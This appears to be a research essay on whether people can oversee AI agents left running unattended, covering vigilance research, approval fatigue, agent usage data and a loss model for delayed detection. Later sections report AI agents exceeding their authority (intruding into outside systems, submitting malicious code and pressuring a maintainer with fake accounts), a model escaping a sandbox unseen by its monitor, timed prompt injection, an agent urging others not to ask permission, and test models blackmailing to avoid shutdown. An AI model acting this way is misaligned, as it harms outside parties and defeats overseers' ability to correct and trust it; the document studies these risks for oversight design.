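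Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one when they are unsure, or they may stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer display would help someone who struggles to spot the signal but not someone whose attention has wandered. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and describe recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced it.

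The decline is not inevitable either. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes an experiment in which people had to respond to most items and hold back on a few. In a demanding version, they correctly held back on 59% of those few in the first of four blocks and 50% in the last. Time on task accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.123). In an easier version, the share stayed at about 65% throughout.

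An agent's log is more varied than most laboratory displays, which may help keep an engineer interested. But several classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, while the migration has one irreversible action an hour on average, and most of those are correct. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms should watch for unlikely faults, though someone then has to notice if an alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings was a traditional way to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

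Most people delegate work to an agent because they have something else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

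A more reliable system may get less scrutiny. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that when automated advice came with a high level of explanation, people with a more reliable aid were worse at rejecting its wrong recommendations than people with a less reliable one. The effect was small to moderate (0.43 standard deviations). This is fairly weak evidence, because reliability had no significant effect on how well people rejected wrong recommendations across the experiment as a whole.

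Complacency doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. Suppose one agent errs in 10% of its actions and its overseer catches 80% of the errors, while a better agent errs in 2% and a complacent overseer catches half. Errors get through in 2% of actions with the first agent and 1% with the second. As with an AI checker, the danger is that the firm overestimates what share of errors the overseer catches.

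People also have little sense of when they are missing something. In the programming experiment, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet many made only generic checks of their own. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

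A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that rise, but the rise also fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps. An engineer who reviews an agent's work rarely gets such feedback, because nobody lists the errors that the review missed.

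### Approval fatigue

People's attention can lapse even when they have to make a decision at every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

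The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would accept 93% of an agent's requests if 93% of them were reasonable. Measuring attention requires knowing what share of the bad requests users refuse.

Yan measured this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. Most of them allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found useful. Excluding that call, they let through 32%. About a third allowed the assistant to read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

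Fatigue is unlikely to explain these results, because participants handled all 18 requests in less than two and a half minutes. They may have approved so many because nothing real was at stake, or because an action that sounds helpful is easy to accept. Over a night with 1,000 requests, fatigue would add to this tendency.

People who use agents regularly describe something like fatigue. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The same paper notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one prompt can lead to another.

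Some approval prompts also give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. All 290 reports were of problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

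The best evidence of how oversight changes over time comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's reviews to 36.8% in the second half (d = 0.25, a small effect). It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

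Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, so it can't establish whether the drop in scrutiny went too far.

### *The Oversight Fallacy*

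An alert, skilled and unhurried person can still fail to oversee an agent. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (published by the research organisation Data & Society in July 2026) draws on fieldwork in the biology laboratory where an agent used one fruit fly to represent a group. The biologists and computer scientists there were testing several agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

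According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires users to know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

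Three oversight practices are auditing a run afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering, which means setting the agent's task, limits and permissions in advance. Auditing exposed the fruit-fly shortcut, but only because the researchers looked beyond the final numbers.

In their monitoring example, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, so a large mistake is quickly visible. But one programming language the laboratory used counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code then runs without an error and the plot still looks plausible.

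To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it. With a short prompt, the agent had to guess at the method, and it did slightly worse in one small trial. A detailed prompt used more computing, and it could also contain so much of the scientific thinking that the team could no longer judge the agent's competence from its success. An ordinary user who spells out every important detail spends time that the agent was meant to save.

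This was one laboratory, whose members were testing agents rather than relying on them. They did not watch the agents continuously, so the fly-leg case is better evidence of what a good visual check can miss than of how live monitoring fails. Still, they had expert knowledge and a professional interest in finding mistakes, which is more than most firms can count on at 07:00. Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build and deploy agents must share the work of oversight. Otherwise users become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had no real means of preventing.

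### Do people need to approve every step?

If people often approve actions carelessly, removing the approval step may do little harm. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that checking every action becomes unnecessary and costly as agents improve, and that people should instead recognise when to look closely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise judges oversight by whether people can find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. On this view, a firm that replaces 1,000 approvals with a few well-chosen ones may improve its oversight.

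Yan's experiment offers some support. In one group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten to the user. This group blocked 54% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this size. But the model had referred all seven actions that went too far, and the group would have blocked fewer if the model had allowed some of them automatically. Even quick, imperfect approval stopped more than half of the unwanted actions, and a firm that dropped approval without replacing it would lose that protection.

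Anthropic built an automatic reviewer to replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts, but warns that it is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Nobody knows how common such review is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

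Selective oversight also needs something to alert the person. Participants in the programming experiment readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, but missed most of the defects that passed the checks. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller can compensate for a fault and so hide it until the fault is beyond control. An agent that works around each error can hide problems in the same way, which is a reason to make it report the errors as well as the result.

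Someone must then be able to act on the alert. In the migration, a warning about the faulty copy would be more useful than hundreds of routine approvals, but only if someone was on call to stop the deletion.

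## Does the pattern show in how agents are used?

If people gain most from agents that nobody watches, we would expect people to supervise longer tasks less and agents to do much of their work at night and on weekends. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Ramp each published relevant data. Anthropic found less human involvement in more complex work, but Ramp found that businesses use much less AI on Sundays than on weekdays. None of the three measured the value of the agents' work.

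### Supervision of complex work

Anthropic used a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and data from Claude Code, both from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, it can follow a whole session rather than one call at a time.

A person took some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved and checked some of its answers by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. The true rates of human involvement are therefore probably lower.

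This is the best evidence so far that oversight weakens as work gets harder to follow, though complexity is not quite the same as length. Anthropic also can't see what its customers do with an agent's output. For example, an engineer may check the finished compiler line by line in a system the company can't access.

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs (Anthropic calls them turns), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

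That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give agents more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also reports approvals and interruptions separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve everything. An interruption shows that the user was present, but in the other 91% of runs, the agent may have been doing well or the user may have been away.

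Most of these runs were too short for the user to be away for long, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares these longest runs, which it puts at about 42 minutes after the decline, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a firm has good reason not to leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time.

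Data on Anthropic's own staff come closest to linking supervision with results. From August to December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models and a better product could explain both changes, so the data don't show that reducing supervision made the work more valuable.

Anthropic also had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Agents that checked whether a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy. This roughly matches the formula from Darapaneni and colleagues, under which actions get less review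 when an error would do less harm. One exception, hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

These averages are reassuring about typical use, but a group of calls with low average risk can still include a dangerous one, and Anthropic left out tasks that only a few customers performed. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's headline figures do not separate the calls a person approved from those that went ahead with nobody involved.

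### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's agent Codex began as a programming tool and now does other office work too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it ran each day for OpenAI staff, people at other organisations, and individual users. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours a day.

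A day can contain 71 hours of work because the researchers added together the hours of agents that ran at the same time. Three agents working around the clock would produce about that total, but so would nine agents during an eight-hour working day. Only the first case requires leaving agents alone overnight, and the study doesn't report when they ran. The second case is possible for at least some staff, since nearly 29% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents running at once at some point that week. But nobody can closely watch nine agents at once, so even someone who never leaves their desk may check each one only occasionally.

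How the researchers counted also affects what the figures can show. They included pauses of up to 30 minutes but dropped longer ones, during which an agent was often waiting for its user. They also excluded non-interactive runs, such as batches of jobs started by a script. These runs are the most likely to be unattended, because a script needs no user at the keyboard. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code also cover only interactive sessions.

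Outside OpenAI, people used Codex far less intensively. About two-thirds of organisational and individual users never had two agents running at once during the week. OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well and can use it without limit, so their usage may indicate where other firms are heading, but it is a poor guide to present practice. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

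People are handing over bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times from the requests of a 0.1% sample of individual users, and the paper describes the results as directional rather than exact. The eight hours refer to a person's time, and an agent might finish such a job in 20 minutes while the user watches.

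### Evidence about nights

OpenAI has come closer to endorsing the claim directly. On 30 March 2026 it posted that at the end of the day, developers hand Codex long, hard tasks such as planning a program's architecture or refactoring (restructuring existing code). The statement, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*, cites the latest usage data but gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether 5% or 50% of long tasks start in the evening, or whether evening tasks are harder than morning ones. The statement is also an advertisement for Codex.

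Some developers do run agents overnight. *The Overnight Agent Pattern* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives a script that starts four Codex agents at 23:00 on weekdays. One writes tests, one converts code to another programming language, one writes documentation and one updates the outside software the program depends on. Each has its own copy of the code and limited permission to change files. The script uses Codex's non-interactive mode, so Johnston and colleagues' figures would not include this work.

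People seem to work somewhat more outside their normal hours once they have AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used timestamps on code changes and reviews to track developers at one company. It counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from a developer's usual time of day in 2024. After developers adopted AI, the off-hours share rose from 7% to 11%, and the average number of weekend days with any activity rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. The off-hours share rose less, by about two percentage points, when each developer was compared with their own earlier record. The paper says its measures overstate the change in hours because developers who produce more leave more timestamps. Some of the people active off-hours may have been starting an agent before bed, while others may have been checking on one, which would mean slightly stronger oversight at night.

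### What Ramp found about Sundays

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines which days of the week businesses used tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. Stevens wrote it with Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which sells company payment cards and spending software. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly, each day's share would be 14.3%. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

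Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms already run large numbers of agents day and night, including weekends. A firm with a backlog of software repairs could run agents on a Sunday as easily as on a Tuesday, and its staff would be out of the way. Most of Ramp's customers apparently don't do this on a large scale.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the comparison with card transactions. Suppose that a share *a* of tokens comes from agents that work evenly through the week, and that the rest follows people's habits, with a Sunday share of *p*. Then

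Sunday share = a/7 + (1 − a)p

If *p* is 6.5%, as for card transactions, the figures imply that around-the-clock agents used 42% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the third quarter of 2026. Such agents are unlikely to have vanished in a year when companies were launching more of them. More likely, many early users were enthusiasts and start-ups that worked on Sundays themselves, and ordinary office workers later made up a larger share of users. People's use of AI may also drop more on Sundays than their card spending does, since business travellers still pay for meals and hotels. If *p* were only 3%, the latest Sunday figure would imply that around-the-clock agents used 29% of tokens.

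The number of unattended runs matters more for accidents than their share, and the number can grow even as the share falls. Sunday use increased if total weekly use grew by more than 56% over the period. Ramp's article doesn't give the growth in total use, but data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, suggest it could have been much more than 56%. PPC Land reports that agents' token use there grew about fourteenfold after February 2026.

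Daily totals also don't show what time of day the work happened. The overnight script described above never starts on a Saturday or Sunday, so a firm that used AI only this way would have a Sunday share close to zero, even though its agents did almost all their work while the office was empty. Stevens and Kharazian's claim about working hours therefore goes beyond what they measured.

A reader commenting on Kharazian's Substack copy of the article (2026) adds that the work itself may arrive on weekdays. If customers send most of their complaints from Monday to Friday, an agent that handles every complaint alone will still be busiest on those days. This objection is persuasive for customer service, but less so for a coding backlog that is there all week.

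The article does not state how many businesses it covers or how Ramp collected the data. Ramp's separate index of AI adoption covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but it relies mainly on card and bill payments, which don't show which day a firm used its tokens. The data more likely came from the token-tracking tool that Bacudo (2026) describes in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*. Ramp developed it with more than 1,300 businesses that manage over 100 trillion tokens a month. In *How we built The Ramp AI Index*, Kharazian accepts the criticism that Ramp's customers are more likely than other firms to adopt AI. If so, around-the-clock agents may be even rarer at other firms. The index also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which people may use more on weekends.

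Public software projects look quite different. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub that carried a marker of an AI agent. In June 2026, the average weekend day had only 13.5% fewer of these pull requests than the average weekday. The drop was 27.9% for the agent Devin and 14.4% for Claude Code, while Google's Jules had no drop. The table converts these figures into shares of the week so they can be compared with Ramp's.

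| What was counted | Share of the week on one weekend day |
|---|---|
| Perfectly even use | 14.3% |
| Jules, public pull requests | 14.3% |
| All agents that Amplifying tracked | 12.9% |
| Devin, public pull requests | 11.2% |
| Business tokens, late 2025 (Stevens, Sundays) | 9.8% |
| Card transactions (Stevens, Sundays) | 6.5% |
| Business tokens, third quarter of 2026 (Stevens, Sundays) | 6.3% |

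The higher weekend shares don't prove that these agents worked alone. Many people contribute to public projects as a weekend hobby and may have been at the keyboard. Amplifying itself treats the size of the weekend drop as a clue to whether an agent's users are businesses or consumers. Its counts omit private projects, and some of its larger estimates can vary by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next. The comparison does show that the customers of one supplier or one payment company don't represent all users.

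OpenAI again appears to be ahead of most firms. According to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a podcast that 100 agents sometimes contribute to a single OpenAI project over a weekend. A firm that does this would be very different from the average firm in Ramp's data.

### Tokens, time and value

All of Ramp's figures count tokens, which are a poor guide to how long an agent works alone and a worse one to what its work is worth. In *Loops*, Vonk (2026) retells an interview in which a Ramp engineer describes giving an agent an experiment to run on the company's product. The agent wrote the code and set itself a reminder to check the next day that users were evenly divided between the versions. It then showed the experiment to more users, and weeks later it proposed a second code change to adopt the winning version. The engineer approved the first change, and everything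 after that ran without him. The agent spent most of those weeks waiting, so a long unattended job may have used few tokens.

An agent that spends a weekend waiting could also look intensely active. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* found that 52 of the firm's 3,808 archived Codex sessions had used half of all the input tokens. Those 52 used a mode in which Codex keeps working towards a goal, and it restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, even when there was nothing to do but wait. Each time the model checked whether the wait was over, it reread hundreds of thousands of tokens.

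Agents' token counts are generally high for a similar reason. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports that agents use about five times as many tokens as people do on OpenRouter. PPC Land adds that more than 85% of agents' tokens come from cached prompts, which are stored text that the model reads again at each step. These figures show that agents now do most of the reading and writing on OpenRouter. They don't measure whether anyone was watching, since a coding agent also uses tokens when a programmer sits beside it all afternoon.

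### Products that run without a prompt

During 2026, companies made it easier to start an agent and leave it to work. The news summary site Tokenfeed describes a Codex feature called Automations, which runs recurring tasks on a schedule, such as a review every Friday or a briefing each morning. The agent returns its results for a person to look at. Tokenfeed also reports that an update on 16 April let Codex schedule future work for itself and automatically resume a long task, if the user switches this on.

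*OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros* (Miranda, 2026) reported in late August that OpenAI was also developing a "persistent" mode, not yet released, in which Codex would not stop by default. According to Gizmodo, code for the feature indicated that the agent would work until the user put it to sleep. A second setting, "Proactivity", appeared to let the agent give itself new tasks after finishing the one it was given. With both settings on, the agent could be doing work overnight that nobody had chosen, whereas a person has at least decided what a scheduled task will do.

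Similar products reached consumers. Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September, and PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes such agents gaining access to people's inboxes, browsers and payment accounts. A household has no staff to monitor an agent overnight and usually no separate test account, so the owner is often the only person who could notice a mistake.

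Some hobbyists had set up always-on agents even earlier. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a January post in which an agent described a "Nightly Build" that it ran at 03:00, while its owner slept. The agent said it fixed one small annoyance each time, for example by adding a shortcut for a common command. It advised other agents not to ask permission, because an owner could always undo bad work in the morning. The post is weak evidence that the agent did what it described, and its advice is sound only for changes that an owner can undo.

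These launches show that companies expect demand for unattended work, but not how much of it customers buy. Muse, a consumer product, launched in the last month of the period that Ramp covered. OpenAI still had not released persistent mode near the end of that period. If these products succeed with businesses, weekend use could rise quickly.

### Testing the claim directly

The data best support the view that the same conditions make autonomy attractive and oversight difficult. More complex work has more steps to approve, and Anthropic found less human involvement in it. The rise in automatic approval also suggests that people value not being interrupted, although it doesn't show how much. These datasets can't show whether the most valuable work still to be automated is hard to check, because they only cover work that people have already given to AI.

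Ramp's finding is evidence against the claim that businesses already get most of their value from agents working while everyone is away. It is still consistent with the idea that an agent would save more labour if a firm could safely leave it alone. Firms may hold back from running agents on weekends because nobody would be there to catch a mistake. One reader of Kharazian's article says that AT&T starts each of its nearly 500 automated workflows under human oversight and loosens control only once accuracy is high enough. If many firms do the same, weekend use will lag behind what agents can do.

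To help answer this question, firms could first record whether a person, a timer or another agent started each run, when it ran, who was available to respond, and what happened to the result. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that counts of what people start leave out agents that run on a schedule or in response to an event. It proposes recording what became of the work instead, a measure that also covers work no person asked for. Ramp could already improve its own test, since it uses cached tokens elsewhere as a rough measure of agent activity. Separating those tokens by hour and day would show whether agents run at different times from chatbots.

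Records alone can't establish cause and effect, because firms will tend to leave the safer jobs unattended. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar jobs to day or night, and to an engineer who watches or one who doesn't. For each job, the researchers would add up the labour saved and the benefit of finishing sooner, then subtract the cost of supervision, later checking and any damage.

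Suppose, with invented figures, that a job done by day is worth $300 if an engineer watches the agent and $500 if no one does. At night, the same job is worth $100 with an engineer watching, who has to be paid more, and $600 without one. Leaving the agent alone then gains $200 by day and $500 at night. If real figures also showed a larger gain at night, that would be direct evidence that autonomy is worth more when oversight is harder to provide. If damage at night reduced the unwatched job's value to $250, the gain would be only $150, and the claim would fail for that kind of work.

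Rare disasters would be the hardest part to measure. If one unattended run in 1,000 destroys a database, there is an 82% chance that an experiment with 200 such runs will include no disasters, in which case the results would make leaving agents alone look better than it is. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of observing at least one. Few firms could produce that many comparable jobs alone, so they would probably have to pool their records, including those of failures they would prefer not to publish.

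## How harm grows while no one is watching

The damage from a fault depends on what it destroys at once and on how long it continues. In its simplest form:

Loss = I + r × (D + T)

I is the immediate irreversible loss, such as the value of a deleted record that has no copy. r is the damage rate, the further harm in each hour the fault continues. D is the detection delay, the time from the harmful action until someone or something notices it. T is the response time, from then until someone or something stops or repairs the problem.

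Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in the overnight migration costs $2,000 at once and another $1,000 an hour until it is repaired, because other systems keep copying the bad records. The engineer arrives at 07:00 and needs half an hour to repair it. If the fault is equally likely to occur at any time between 21:00 and 07:00, the repair starts five hours later on average, and the average loss is $7,500.

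An automatic check every hour cuts the average detection delay to half an hour. How much harm this prevents depends on who receives the alarm. An on-call engineer might take half an hour to wake up and understand the problem, then another half hour to repair it. If the alarm only emails someone who is asleep, the agent keeps running with the fault until morning.

| Arrangement | Average detection delay | Average response time | Average loss |
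|---|---|---|---|
| No check until 07:00 | 5 hours | 0.5 hours | $7,500 |
| Hourly check, alarm wakes an on-call engineer | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | $3,500 |
| Hourly check, alarm waits until morning | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | $7,500 |

The unread alarm may do little more than save the engineer a few minutes of searching at 07:00. A check that contained the fault automatically would reduce the loss to about $2,500.

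These figures assume that the check catches the fault the first time. If each check catches only half of the remaining faults, the average detection delay rises to about an hour and a half. A check that only counts records will never catch wrongly merged customers.

Longer unattended intervals do disproportionate damage, because more faults occur and each one waits longer. If λ is the number of faults per hour and H is the length of the interval, the expected damage during the wait for someone to arrive is

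rλH² / 2

Doubling the interval therefore quadruples this damage. There are 58 hours between 21:00 on Friday and 07:00 on Monday, so an agent that worked through the weekend at the same pace would cause about 34 times as much of this damage as it would on a single weeknight. If someone checked every hour and responded promptly, the damage would grow only in proportion to the length of the run.

The damage rate can also rise during the wait. If it started at $1,000 an hour and doubled every two hours, the average loss would be about $29,800 with no check and about $4,000 with the hourly check and the on-call engineer. Faults early in the night account for most of the $29,800. With no check, a fault at 21:00 would cost about $109,000 by the time the engineer had repaired it.

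Sometimes the loss rises sharply at a particular moment. A faulty copy does little harm until the agent deletes the original, so someone needs to detect the fault and respond before then. In other cases, such as PocketOS's deleted database, nearly all the loss is immediate, and a faster alarm would prevent almost none of it.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and conflicting aims

Honest mistakes fit the formula best, since they can happen at any time. They do the most harm when later work builds on them. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If errors are independent, such a system has a 36% chance of completing all 20 steps without one, about the same as the migration agent's chance of an error-free night.

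An agent that tests its own work can correct some of these errors before they spread. A person who checked in every half hour could also limit the damage, because at most 50 actions would build on a mistake before someone could notice it. An honest agent may report the problem itself, as the one that emptied the developer's website database did within minutes, but at 02:00 there may be nobody to read the report.

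Outsiders can plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The migration agent is less exposed than an agent that answers email, though a customer could have typed instructions into a notes field.

An outsider who knows the engineer's hours can time an attack for the start of the night. The fault then goes unnoticed for ten hours instead of an average of five, and the loss in the example rises from $7,500 to $12,500. The outsider can also choose an action that can't be undone, and can try repeatedly while the office is empty. If each planted message has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 87%. A person who saw the first few could stop the agent or block the sender.

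An agent that pursues aims its operator does not share could likewise choose when to act and lengthen the detection delay by hiding what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has some evidence of how well current models could do this. It asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while an automatic monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

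Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. Because AISI asked for the attempts, the results measure what the model can do and are weak evidence of how often it would try by itself. They also suggest that an hourly check that works well on honest mistakes may work much less well on an agent trying to avoid it.

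### Agents that exceeded their authority

AISI had seen an agent go beyond its task without being asked. In July 2026, AISI was testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI identified the incident that month and found that it had caused no real-world harm.

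This was one of nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The lack of supervision did not cause the actions, and blocking internet access would have protected the maintainer whether or not anyone was watching. AISI has since changed its practice. It also investigated the model's behaviour because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

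Another case went unnoticed for at least six months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet. Anthropic discovered the intrusion only after a review that began in July.

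An incident at OpenAI prompted that review. On 21 July the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests, and it discovered the misbehaviour only after the models had got into outside systems. Running the monitors would have given OpenAI a chance to stop the models sooner, though their absence did not create the vulnerability.

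Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three intrusions, but the AI agent it used to look for relevant records missed a set that included the January case. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records to share with METR, then widened the search to 481 million records. A first filter picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. A person spending one minute on each filtered record would need about 77 years of full-time work.

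Damage may nearly stop when a test run ends, even if the intrusion is detected six months later, because the agent itself does no more harm. But unless the affected organisation had noticed the intrusion itself, it had no reason to look for unwanted changes or close the weakness the model had used. Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

Detection can also work well without anyone reading an agent's log. In a different security test, made impossible to solve by a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' systems. UK AISI reports that this triggered a security alert, and that the model did no damage and no information leaked. The alert came from the systems under attack, so no one had to be following the agent's work.

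The deletions described earlier had causes other than a lack of monitoring. Summer Yue's agent had lost an instruction, and in the two database cases the agent's access was enough to cause the accident at any time.

Published incidents may understate how much the absence of human observers contributes to harm. A person who sees an agent delete an inbox can report it immediately, while a firm may never notice that a few hundred records were changed overnight. If it does notice, it may not be able to tell that an agent changed them. The known cases are therefore good evidence of how agents exceed their authority, but a poor basis for estimating how often this happens when nobody is watching.

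### Do models behave differently when nobody is watching?

So far the loss formula has treated an agent's behaviour as the same whether or not anyone is watching. If some agents behave worse when they appear to be alone, the expected loss from an unattended run is higher than supervised trials would suggest. Researchers cannot directly measure how a model behaves unobserved, but they can compare how it behaves when it suspects a test or a monitor with how it behaves when it does not.

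Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the best-known early attempt. Researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices with access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

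The difference is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model treated a scenario as real, so whatever led it to do so in one run may also have made blackmail more likely. They also contrived the scenarios to leave few good options, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models are several generations old.

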